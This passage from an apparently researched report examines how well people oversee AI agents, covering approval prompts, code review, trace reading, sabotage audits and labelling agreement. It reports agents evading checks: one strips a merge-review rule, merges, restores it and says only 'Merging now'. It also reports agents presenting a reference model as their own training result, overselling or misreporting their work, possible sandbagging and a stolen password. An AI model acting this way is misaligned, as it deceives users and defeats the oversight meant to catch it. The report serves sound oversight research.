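| Unwanted actions per session | One, sometimes after 50 or more other prompts | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Participants | Paid professional testers | US adults outside the software industry | Unpaid volunteers |

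The severity of the actions can't explain the low figure, because a clearly dangerous command should be easier to refuse than a $12 insurance policy.

The number of prompts can't explain most of the gap either. Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous actions even early in a session, before fatigue had much time to build up, while Yan's first group stopped 60% over 18 prompts. Fatigue might account for the testers' further drop to 5%.

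The wording of an approval prompt can make a large difference. When Hossain and colleagues added the exact details of the action, the user's original restriction and a log of the earlier steps, other volunteers stopped 68% of the unsafe requests, compared with 45% for the short prompt. Also spelling out the combined consequence raised this to 76%, though the gain over 68% could be due to chance. With the longer prompts, people took about twice as long over each decision and refused 12% to 14% of the harmless requests, up from 8%. Their d′ still rose from about 1.3 with the short prompt to 1.8 with the fullest one, which means they got better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones.

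Yan's prompts were in plain language, such as "Read your recent bank transactions", while coding agents usually show the command itself. This probably made the task easier for Yan's participants. But professional testers should be better than most people at reading commands, and the commands they saw were supposed to be obviously dangerous. It seems more likely that many testers didn't read the commands than that they didn't understand them.

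The testers had less reason to check each action than Yan's participants did. Yan told participants that their job was to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", whereas the testers' job was coding and each prompt interrupted it. Professionals may also have a habit of clicking "allow" from their daily work, which people who have never used an agent haven't formed.

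The base rate could explain the whole gap. As in the luggage searches, a reviewer who knows that dangers are rare and tries only to make as few mistakes as possible will miss many of the dangers. If one prompt in 51 is dangerous, and this reviewer has the same d′ as Yan's first group (1.8), they would stop about 10% of the dangerous commands. People who just want to get on with their work may behave similarly.

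One comparison within Yan's experiment does not support this explanation. In the group with the screening model, people had fewer prompts to answer, and 70% of the prompts were overreach instead of 39%. If the explanation were right, they should have stopped more of the overreach, but they stopped slightly less. The difference could be chance, and these base rates are far higher than one in 51. People may also have trusted the assistant more because it handled routine actions without asking.

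None of the three experiments varied the base rate, the number of prompts, the participants and the task separately, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Anthropic's missing false-alarm rate would help, if Anthropic recorded the testers' answers to the harmless prompts. The mistake-minimising reviewer would refuse only about one harmless prompt in a thousand. If the testers refused about that many, their low hit rate could be a response to how rare dangerous actions were. If they refused several in a hundred, they were much worse than Yan's participants at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, and a low base rate alone couldn't explain the result.

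## How often do people find the fault in an agent's finished work or log?

In experiments published in 2026, people found only about half of the faults in agents' finished work, although someone reviewing finished work can take their time, run tests and compare the answer with other sources. They found far fewer when an expert had planted the faults to mislead them. People who missed a fault were often about as confident as people who found one.

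### Code that passes its checks

A *silent defect* is a fault in an agent's work that the visible checks do not reveal. To see how often people find one, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python a coding agent and six short tasks. In each task the agent wrote one function, such as one that calculates how much each club member owes. Two of the six functions were correct, two had a silent defect, and two failed the automatic checks, with a comment that pointed out the problem.

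Participants had to pass those checks before submitting their work, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and ask the agent about it.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In four other tasks they recognised the defect but failed to fix it, so they noticed about 45%. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often participants tried to fix code that was already correct, so we can't calculate d′.

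Some defects were much harder to find than others. One function was meant to merge overlapping bookings for the same room, but the agent's version also merged back-to-back classes, such as one from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11. Only one person in 12 fixed it, while nine in 12 fixed the defect in a billing function. The overall rate of 39% therefore depends a great deal on which six defects the researchers chose. It might have been near 8% if all six had been like the booking defect, or near 75% if all had been like the billing one.

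Two-thirds of the functions had some kind of fault, which should have kept people alert. They would probably miss more faults with an agent that is nearly always right, because people are more likely to overlook things that rarely appear (the low-prevalence effect).

### Where the checking goes wrong

The billing function was supposed to add up approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds as well. If a member is charged $50 and then refunded $50, the balance should be zero, but the code makes it $50.

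Anyone who tries that example can see the defect. Rerunning the example supplied with the task, or asking the agent to check its own code, may well not reveal it. Testing a cancelled charge won't reveal it, because the code handles cancelled charges correctly. A person who tries a refund still has to realise that $50 is wrong, correct the code, and test it again.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each of the 71 silent defects.

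| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested anything specific to the task. Once participants had produced evidence of the defect, they understood it 30 times out of 35. So the main difficulty was working out what to test. A reviewer who tells the agent to "check the code" leaves the agent to work that out, even though it has just overlooked the problem.

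Participants fixed 27.8% of silent defects in the first three tasks of the session and 51.4% in the last three. They were no more likely to check beyond the required minimum (about 92% in the first half and 91% in the second), but more of their checks fitted the task. When they had evidence of a defect, they recognised it in 19 of 20 cases, up from 11 of 15.

Between rounds, participants saw the results of their first three solutions. One said that failing a task they thought they had passed suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Each participant also received the correct code, the silent defect and the visible failure in the same order in both rounds, so an observant participant could have guessed where the next defect would be. People at work seldom learn so quickly what they missed. The first-round figure may therefore better indicate how often they find faults without a warning,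 although participants were also still getting used to the tool in that round.

### Confidence and time

Participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they failed to fix a silent defect. In the first round, their confidence averaged 4.12 when they failed and 4.30 when they succeeded. Seeing their results between rounds didn't noticeably improve how well their confidence predicted whether they were right.

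Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions worked better. Sixteen of them fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the task where they succeeded. But they gave the ratings after the task, and finding a bug probably makes people feel that they checked thoroughly.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone on repairing and retesting the code, so another five minutes wouldn't necessarily have revealed the missed defects. Participants also spent longer on the room bookings (8.7 minutes), where almost everyone failed, than on the billing function (6.1 minutes), where most succeeded.

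Participants spent 62% of the time not typing in successful attempts, compared with 43% in failed ones, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by how busy they looked could therefore easily misjudge them. Heart rate and breathing did not distinguish successful from failed attempts, and eye movements did not do so reliably.

Kaufman and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar mismatch between confidence and accuracy. They showed 86 Python programmers assertions written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code stating a condition that should always be true, such as a balance never being negative. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident about both. If each judgement was a simple yes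 or no, d′ was only about 0.6. Poor explanations made the programmers less accurate and more confident.

### Just after a visible failure

An obvious failure might make people check the agent's next piece of work more carefully. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that the failure briefly renewed people's attention and that a single success let it lapse.

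Very few cases support this. The 11 tasks came from six people, and two more successes would have raised the rate to 27%. The difference was barely statistically significant in the main test (p = 0.046). The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The two groups add up to 13 fixes in 35 tasks, but the reported overall rate for silent defects after a visible failure is 40%, which would be 14 fixes. If the extra fix belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 18%.

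The 9% is also oddly far below the roughly 39% of silent defects that participants fixed when the defect came before that round's visible failure. If a failure gives people a boost that wears off, they should return to about the 39% level, not fall below it. They may have become complacent after a success, but with so few people the drop could easily be due to chance.

### Does programming skill help?

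The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose with how well they said they knew Python.

| Self-rated skill | People | Silent defects fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

This trend was statistically significant (p = 0.041), but each person encountered only two silent defects, so if the beginners had caught one more, their rate would have risen by about eight points. Even the advanced programmers missed more than 40% of the silent defects.

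People who often handed multi-step tasks to AI agents were not detectably more thorough or successful than people who rarely did. That makes sense if the hard part is knowing what to test. Someone can use an agent every day without learning that back-to-back bookings are a common source of errors, but a programmer who has written a booking system may have mishandled them before.

Beginners have the most reason to distrust their own review of an AI's code, but they don't seem to be correspondingly less confident in the result. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed people who write code for research and found that less experienced programmers reported more confidence in the AI than in themselves, while those with more than about four years of experience reported the reverse. The beginners may well be right that the AI programs better than they do, but they still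 have to decide when it has made a mistake.

Skilled developers face the same problem when they work outside their expertise. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice*. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. This developer had reviewed every line and thought "they looked legit", but admitted they weren't able to judge Go code.

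### Reading what a web agent did

A reviewer can at least test code, but when an agent searches the web to answer a question, the reviewer often has little to go on except the answer and the agent's account of how it got there. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people use such accounts, which they call traces. Each study had 12 participants and used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft. All the participants worked for a large technology firm and knew something about agents.

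In the opening study, people ran three tasks at once and could watch, correct or rerun the agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times in a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three of the people involved noticed, and none of them went on to get the right answer.

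Across all three tasks, 16 of 31 completed attempts by a person and an agent together went wrong. This figure combines the agent's mistakes with people's failure to catch or correct them, so it isn't the rate at which people missed faults.

Reading the log doesn't help if the log is wrong. One participant asked for extra items with a pizza order. The agent recorded in its log that it had added three to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

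Participants also found the ordinary trace long and repetitive. For the next study, the researchers designed three shorter ones by hand:

- The *Flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined in order.
- The *Citation* design explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The *Specification* listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, and the assumptions the agent had made along the way.

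Twelve people, eight of them from the opening study, then judged finished answers with each design. They could still open the full trace.

| | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds |

People used each design on a different set of three questions, two of them with wrong answers, so the Specification may look best only because the errors in its set were more obvious. People were also slowest overall with the Specification, and they turned to the full trace more often than with the other designs, partly because a checklist didn't show how the agent had reached its answer.

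### When the process looks reasonable

The most common reason people gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that the overall process "looks quite reasonable", and another wrote that the steps seemed logical.

A sensible plan can still lead to a wrong answer if the agent carries out one step badly. For the aquarium question, an agent should look up the ticket and pass prices, multiply the ticket prices by four visits, and subtract. A reviewer who sees those steps in a flowchart will probably approve of them, and may never learn that the agent guessed one of the prices. In the fruit-fly analysis, by contrast, a wrong method happened to give the right number. A reviewer who checks only the process or only the answer can therefore miss a fault.

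The process did help people notice when a step was missing. One participant caught an error because the agent was supposed to find reviews by people with children, but the flowchart showed no check for that. Reviewers can compare the steps with what they would have done, but to find a badly executed step they have to open it and check the details.

Supporting evidence could mislead people in the same way. Some participants trusted an answer because a screenshot seemed to back up each claim, even though they hadn't looked at every screenshot.

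The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took similar shortcuts at work. Several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and one said of the intermediate steps, "I don't care what it does in between." Others relied on passing tests or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. These habits save a lot of reading, and most of the developers gave their agents small tasks where a quick look may often be enough. But developers can't detect a silent defect from passing tests, because such a defect by definition passes the checks.

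### A faster check that didn't catch more errors

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the Specification into the full trace. Below the agent's answer, reviewers saw a list of requirements, each marked with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and then a list of the agent's assumptions. Clicking an item took them to the highlighted passage or screenshot that supported it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

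The researchers report the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

- People who caught an error did so faster with the new interface (g = −0.65, 95% confidence interval −1.54 to 0.12).
- Overall accuracy was about the same (g = 0.18, −0.52 to 0.94).
- People who missed an error were more confident that the answer was right (g = 0.85, 0.01 to 1.88).

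None of these effects is certain, because only the interval for the effect on confidence excludes zero, and it barely does. Readers can work out the counts behind the accuracy figures from the published averages.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
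| Confidence after catching an error, out of 7 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence after missing an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught the same number of errors with either interface. They were slightly more accurate with the new one only because they rejected fewer correct answers. With the new interface, they were also more confident after missing an error than after catching one.

The green ticks may partly explain this. The researchers added them by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. Reviewers who relied on the ticks were trusting the agent's account of its own work, a form of automation bias. A version that checked each requirement independently might do better, though it would also make mistakes.

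Participants could use a web browser freely, and many did the task themselves. That probably helped them catch errors with either interface, and may have hidden a difference between the two. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life, so people who review an agent's answers at home or at work may catch fewer than 13 in 24.

### Deliberate sabotage in a long record

The participants in the studies by Dissanayake's and Grunde-McLaughlin's teams were ordinary users judging a few minutes' work, and nobody had arranged the record to deceive them. Neither study tested dedicated auditors, deliberate misconduct or very long logs.

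*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation. A human researcher, standing in for a capable but untrustworthy AI, carried out ten research projects honestly, then repeated nine of them while trying to reach a misleading conclusion without being caught. Some of the nine had two sabotaged versions, so there were 12 sabotaged records and ten honest ones. Each project took up to two weeks.

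The 25 auditors, whose experience of machine learning and AI safety varied, completed 104 audits. They had 90 minutes of working time for each record, plus two reports written by an AI auditor, and could rerun the code or do new experiments. They knew that each record had an even chance of being sabotaged.

The auditors could hardly tell sabotaged records from honest ones. In a randomly chosen pair of audits, one of each kind, the auditor of the sabotaged record was more suspicious 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% interval runs from 37% to 77%, so the true figure could be no better than chance or moderately good. If a record counts as flagged when the auditor thought sabotage at least 54% likely, the auditors flagged the record in 51% of audits of sabotaged records and 31% of audits of honest ones, a d′ of about 0.5.

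They had even more trouble saying what was wrong. In 155 chances to identify a planted fault, the auditors fully identified it 17% of the time, partly identified it 9% of the time, and otherwise missed it. Finding one fault didn't necessarily lead them to the others. In one record, four of five auditors fully identified a major fault, but all five missed two other major ones.

This task was harder than finding a defect in a short function, partly because the saboteur knew the honest result in advance and chose faults that would be hard to see. Honest research also contains bugs, dead ends and questionable choices, so an auditor who found a flaw still had to decide whether it was deliberate. Auditors had just 90 minutes to review up to two weeks of work, although extra time within the audit brought only a small and uncertain improvement.

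One person planted all the sabotage, so another saboteur's work might be easier or harder to catch. Shenoy and colleagues also think auditors with more experience of AI safety research might do much better. Some newer AI models scored higher than the human auditors. Claude Fable 5.1, the best at identifying the planted faults, fully identified 32% of them without running any experiments, but the researchers couldn't rule out that its lead over people was due to chance.

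### Watching live or reading afterwards

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise an agent as it runs, because reviewing only its outputs can't reliably catch its errors. But the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents live, and most read the agent's reasoning only when something prompted them to.

A fair comparison would show the same failures to some reviewers live and to others afterwards. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) did this, but with AI models as the reviewers. It used recorded runs in which an agent did office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds. The later reviewers knew that the run had failed and could replace any one action. The live reviewers didn't know how the run would end, and could replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible. The researchers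 then restored the system to the point of the replaced action and let the agent continue, to see whether the run would now succeed.

GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the best models at repairing failures afterwards, but the worst of the five tested live. On the same runs, its repair score was 14.5 percentage points lower when it had to intervene live. Part of the drop may come from not knowing that anything was wrong. A person watching an agent live has the same disadvantage, whereas someone reading a log because a customer has complained already knows there is something to find.

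We can't infer from this result how large the gap would be for people. A person would have to follow failed runs that averaged 66 steps, and a live reviewer would have to decide whether to intervene about 17 times per run. Boredom and approval fatigue might lower the reviewer's hit rate in later decisions, an effect that a test of AI models can't measure.

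## How far do people who label agent transcripts agree?

People who label agent transcripts agree fairly well once they settle on shared definitions. Several research teams report a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.75 to 0.9. Agreement can be far lower before the definitions are settled, or when a category has a vague boundary. Most of these figures concern how well a run went or why it failed, so they are little evidence of how far people agree that an action was unauthorised or that a shortcut was cheating.

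### How researchers label a transcript

Researchers first choose the unit that people will judge. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) used the whole run. Six experts on web agents answered three yes-or-no questions about 1,302 runs, which were whether the agent achieved its goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated itself without making progress. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) used a smaller unit, the span, which records a single operation such as a call to a model or a tool. Annotators for *AgentAsk* (2025) labelled each message that one agent sent to another, and those for *AgentProcessBench* (2026) labelled each step.

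There is no standard unit for labelling agent transcripts. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, complain that every study of agent failures builds its own throwaway labelling tool, and that existing tools leave the smallest unit unclear. The choice of unit can itself create disagreement. In the sales example, two people who both noticed the stolen password might disagree about whether the run succeeded, since Leeds reappeared in the report. If they judged the run line by line, they would probably both flag line 6.

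The researchers also write a codebook, which defines each label and gives rules for borderline cases. For example, an agent that calls the same tool repeatedly makes one error in many places. Deshpande and colleagues told AI models doing the same labelling task to mark only the last call in such a series, but to mark the first instance of any other kind of error. Without a rule like this, two people could notice the same problem, mark different lines and appear to disagree.

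Ideally, people label the same transcripts independently, compare their answers and settle the differences. Lù and colleagues' annotators discussed ambiguous runs until they had a clear answer. For *OSReward* (2026), three people labelled each run, and any disagreement went to further review.

The annotators for *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) identified the agent and the step responsible for each failure, and they jointly reviewed uncertain cases until everyone agreed. This makes for a better answer key, but it also guarantees that the final labels are unanimous. A firm whose auditors work alone needs to know how far people agree before they discuss the cases.

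### The published figures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest figures for agreement before and after refining the categories. It lists 14 ways in which groups of cooperating agents fail, such as repeating a step or withholding information from another agent, and the list is now known as MAST. Three experts independently labeled five runs using a draft of the list, and their kappa was only 0.24. They then split, merged, added and redefined categories until they agreed about all five runs. Their kappa was 0.92 on five new runs and 0.84 on another five.

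The study's headline figure of 0.88 matches the average of the last two rounds. Including the first round would lower the average to 0.67. The rounds were also small, with five runs and 14 failure types giving each pair of experts 70 yes-or-no judgements to compare. The scores of an AI annotator tested against the experts suggest that about a sixth of the answers were "yes". At that rate, one extra disagreement would lower a pair's kappa by about 0.05, so one or two judgements could account for the difference between 0.92 and 0.84.

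Two studies used more runs. Three people labelled 536 failures for *Repair or Resample?* (2026), and three experts labelled 50 runs by research agents for *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026).

| Study | Who labelled what | Agreement | When measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues, first round | 3 experts, failure types in 5 runs | Kappa 0.24 | Before discussion |
| Cemri and colleagues, later rounds | Same 3 experts, 5 new runs each time | Kappa 0.92 and 0.84 | Before discussing the new runs, but after reworking the codebook |
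| Lù and colleagues | 2 annotators per run, success of one agent's runs on up to 100 tasks | 89.3% | Not stated |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Reviewers checked existing labels in 63 runs | Changed 5.6% and 5.3% of spans in two sets | After seeing the first labels |
| *AgentProcessBench* | 2 experts per run, every step | 89.1%, kappa 0.77 | Before discussion |
| *Repair or Resample?* | 3 people, combination of failure categories in 536 cases | Kappa 0.57 | Before discussion |
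| *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* | 3 experts, failure types in 50 runs | Kappa 0.85 | Last of five rounds |
| *AgentAsk* | Several professionals, messages in 824 logs | Kappa 0.84 | After cross-checking and adjudication |

### Why the figures aren't comparable

Two of the studies found about 89% agreement, but one figure is for whole runs and the other for single steps. If disagreements were random, two people who agreed on 89.1% of steps would agree on every step of a ten-step run only about 31% of the time.

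The kappa that corresponds to a given raw agreement also depends on the base rate of success. The experts judged the agent successful in 42.3% of the runs that Lù and colleagues used to check agreement. If both annotators said "success" about that often, 89.3% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78. If both had said "success" for only 10% of runs, the same agreement would give a kappa of about 0.41.

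Lù and colleagues report agreement only on whether the agent succeeded. Agreement could easily be much worse on their question about side effects, which is much closer to a question about overreach. The published scores of AI judges on that question imply that the experts answered "yes" for fewer than one run in ten.

*Repair or Resample?* provides the best evidence that agreement depends on the question asked, because the same three people answered several questions about the same 536 failures. Their kappa was 0.81 for the type of point at which the run failed. All three picked the same point in 74% of cases, but they gave the same combination of failure categories in only 52%. They agreed least on whether the agent had repeated itself or stalled, with a kappa of 0.37. An agent that tries a search three times might be stuck or persistent, and the codebook didn't distinguish the two clearly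 enough. When the team settled the final labels, it wrote an explicit rule for this category, which accounted for 86 of the 123 category labels it added.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* similarly reports that experts found it easier to agree about failures that leave concrete evidence, such as code that contradicts the agent's report, than about failures in the agent's judgement. The overall kappa of 0.85 therefore doesn't apply equally to every kind of failure.

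The figures from Deshpande and colleagues don't measure independent agreement, because the reviewers started from someone else's labels and may have been inclined to leave them alone. The percentages also include spans in which nobody found an error. If every change involved a span with an error, the reviewers changed about one in six such spans. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) later reported that the annotators placed related errors sometimes in the tool's output and sometimes in the model's, and that some of their explanations contradicted the text they had marked.

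Some other agreement figures involve AI models, so they don't measure how often people agree with each other. In *CooperBench* (2026), human experts matched an AI model's labels on 48 of 50 runs, which supports using that model as a labeller. Huang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 between two AI models.

### Agreeing about a fault and finding it

Two people may agree about a fault pointed out to them, yet differ greatly in which faults they find on their own. For *MASIF* (2026), an AI model labelled faults in how groups of agents worked, and two people then independently searched 45 of the runs for faults it had missed. Together they found 21, only five of which both people had found.

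If each person found 13 missed faults, including 5 that both found, and their chances of noticing any given fault were independent, there would have been about 34 missed faults in total (13 × 13 ÷ 5). Each person would have found fewer than four in ten of them, and both would have overlooked about 13. The real number could be higher, because two people tend to notice the same obvious faults. But one person may have seen some of the other's faults and decided that they weren't faults. Either way, a single auditor reading such logs could easily miss much of what a second would report.

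Experts can also agree on a wrong label, or a lone expert's mistake can go unchecked. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that one expert re-examined 30 runs that Lù and colleagues' annotators had labelled successful, and judged eight of them to be failures. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one showing a phone screenshot. The expert who re-examined the runs could be wrong about some of the eight, and with only 30 runs, the true share of failures among those labelled successful could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%.

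### What do expertise and calibration change?

In the study by Cemri and colleagues, agreement among three experts rose from 0.24 to 0.92 after they compared their interpretations. Knowing the subject had not been enough for them to label consistently. The later rounds used new runs, so the experts could not have improved by memorising the answers.

We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the better codebook rather than from practice and discussion. The three experts had rewritten the definitions themselves, so they knew what each was meant to cover, including anything they forgot to write down. A newcomer with the same codebook might agree with them much less. Like the Manchester camera operators, who all worked in one control room, the experts could also have come to share the same mistakes.

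Worked examples seem to help AI models label transcripts. In a test by Cemri and colleagues, a model's kappa with the experts rose from 0.58 with definitions alone to 0.77 with examples added. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that AI reviewers did best with concrete examples of both what to flag and what to leave alone. Examples may help people too, but neither comparison tested this.

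*AgentProcessBench* required its annotators to pass a proficiency test and complete a tutorial. Their kappa of 0.77 is good for step-by-step labels, but no comparison group skipped the tutorial, so its effect on agreement is unknown. The annotators also saw reference material that included AI outputs, though they were told to check each step themselves. Two annotators who accepted the same wrong suggestion would count as agreeing.

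None of these studies compares experts with crowd workers on the same agent transcripts or measures agreement about suspicious conduct before and after training. Cemri and colleagues come closest, but their categories describe ways of failing at a task, and an agent can overreach while doing the task perfectly.

### Agreement on a narrow question

Yan reports some of the highest agreement among people who judged material about agents. Three annotators independently labelled 120 agent tools, including some chosen because they were ambiguous or because a mistake would be serious. They recorded what each tool could do (such as read, delete or spend), whether it handled sensitive data, and whether it affected anything beyond the user's own environment. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.88 for the type of action, and kappa was 0.89 for the other two questions.

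But the annotators judged only each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, without seeing an agent use it. Three people can easily agree that a tool for opening files gives access to private information and still disagree about whether an agent should have used it to open the IT manager's settings file. To decide that, they would need to know what the user asked for, what the firm allows and what happened earlier in the run.

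### Was the action authorised?

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the AI research group Transluce tried to write rules for that kind of judgement. It had a language model examine 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission, and "overselling", in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is.

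Under Transluce's rules, a user authorises a bypass by naming it or by approving it while clearly understanding what it is. If the agent explains that an automatic check is failing and offers to skip it, "go ahead" counts as permission, but a general instruction such as "just get it done" doesn't. Even if the accountant in the sales example had said "just get it done", that wouldn't have authorised the use of the administrator's password.

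In one severe case, a project's settings required someone to review new code before it was merged into the main version. The agent removed the requirement, merged its code and restored the requirement, telling the user only "Merging now". Most reviewers would probably object to that. Another session is harder to judge. The agent repeatedly overrode such protections, and the user responded by giving it more code to submit. Transluce suggests that this user may have been glad to skip the usual process. Reviewers could disagree about whether the user had consented or just hadn't noticed, and they might not be able to tell from the transcript.

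Reviewers who notice the same things can also disagree because they have different thresholds for flagging them. In the public sessions that Transluce examined, the model found overselling in 34.7%, but severe overselling in only 1.8%. If one reviewer flagged all of these cases and another flagged only the severe ones, they would disagree on about a third of sessions, and their kappa would be about 0.07.

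The rules include a "tough call" label for cases where the evidence is about equally strong on both sides. In one example, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The agent had some reason to think the link was there, because it had added the link to the code and the update had gone through. Transluce predicts in its notes that repeated judgements of this example would be split.

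Transluce's staff checked the model's work, but they don't report how far people agreed with one another. They ran the rules on 100 random sessions, spot-checked the cases flagged as severe, and compared the results with a small set they had labelled by hand. They then used a second model to generate a defence of the agent whenever the first had flagged something severe, and reviewed the disagreements. These checks mainly guard against false alarms in severe cases, so we can learn little from them about how many violations the model missed.

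### Is a shortcut cheating?

A shortcut is cheating only if it breaks a rule, and the rule may be unclear. CAISI ran into this with CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws. The instructions forbade agents to look up more details about a flaw online, but CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to download the target program's source code, as a human security researcher often would. A strict reader of the instructions could have labeled that cheating, while a security expert might have accepted it as normal practice.

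To find unclear rules, CAISI ran several AI reviewers and examined the cases on which they disagreed. It rewrote the rule to permit downloading the source code but not looking up analyses of the flaw or ready-made attacks. With clearer rules like this one, its AI reviewers raised fewer false alarms. People also checked the cases that the AI reviewers flagged, and CAISI kept their labels for later tests, but it doesn't report how often these people agreed with each other.

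MALT (METR, 2025) is a dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts for testing AI monitors. Contractors and METR staff reviewed 2,690 of them. METR presumes the other 8,229 are harmless, but estimates that 6% of those, or about 490, are mislabeled. This error rate doesn't measure agreement between reviewers, and the main text gives no agreement figure for the reviewed transcripts.

Some of the cheating in MALT is hard to dispute. One agent had to speed up a program that trains a model. Instead of training anything, it linked to the finished reference model and presented that as its result. Other shortcuts are less clear. One agent attacked a cipher by trying every possible value for part of the key, which might be a lazy workaround or a legitimate solution. METR put brute-force attempts under "miscellaneous" instead of counting them as cheating.

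METR also labels a run if the agent attempts the behaviour, even if the attempt fails, and says that this can be "ambiguous or up to interpretation". A reviewer who counted only successful cheating would label some of these runs differently.

### Does intent matter?

Two reviewers may agree about what an agent did but disagree about why. One agent in MALT gave up on a task after using about half of the text it was allowed to produce. It might have been sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it could), or it might have run out of ideas. METR warns that an agent's behavior can fit some of its labels for innocent reasons. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors had the same problem deciding whether a flaw in a research project was sabotage or an accidental bug.

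Transluce avoids part of the problem by defining overselling as leaving a reasonable user with a false picture that the agent could easily have corrected. A reviewer therefore doesn't have to decide whether the agent meant to mislead. But the agent's apparent state of mind matters again when the model rates how severe a case is. A false claim can count as severe if the agent's reasoning shows that it knew the claim was false, while an honest misreading of a test result does not.

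Defining overselling by its effect probably makes it easier for reviewers to agree, because they can compare the agent's message with the results it had received. But under this definition, a high kappa would not show that reviewers could tell a lie from a mistake, a difference that may matter a great deal to a security team deciding whether to keep using an agent.

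## What carries over from watching video to overseeing agents?

No published study appears to have directly tested whether findings about watching video apply to overseeing agents, either by giving the same people both tasks or by running the same experiment in both settings. The case for applying them therefore depends on how similar the tasks are, and on how well people do at intermediate tasks such as sorting security alerts and reviewing code. That evidence suggests that people who oversee agents will miss a larger share of harmful actions when such actions are rare. They may not tire in the same way as people watching video, at least if they can read at their own pace. Expertise helped most camera operators only a little, but it may help reviewers of agents more, because they need technical knowledge to understand what they see.

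The closest experiment is in *Cognitive Load-based Affective Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams* (2023). Working in pairs, people each watched up to five camera feeds while robots moved along a corridor. The experiment combined video with autonomous machines, but participants did ordinary camera monitoring and did not have to judge whether a robot had done something it shouldn't.

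To test directly whether findings about watching video apply to reading logs, researchers could stage a series of office thefts, film them, and keep a text log of the doors opened, badges used and computers unlocked. If people missed about as many thefts in the log as on video, there would be much better grounds for applying surveillance research to agent oversight.

### Moving pictures and lines of text

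The woman with the parcel was gone after nine seconds, but the password theft in the sales example stays in the log. Someone reading that log or answering an approval prompt can look for as long as they like, so they are more like an airport screener with a bag on the screen than an operator watching a street. When they miss something, it's probably more often because they decided too soon that there was nothing to find than because their attention briefly lapsed.

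Watching an agent live resembles watching a street, because the watcher doesn't control the pace. The agent may also act faster than anyone can read.

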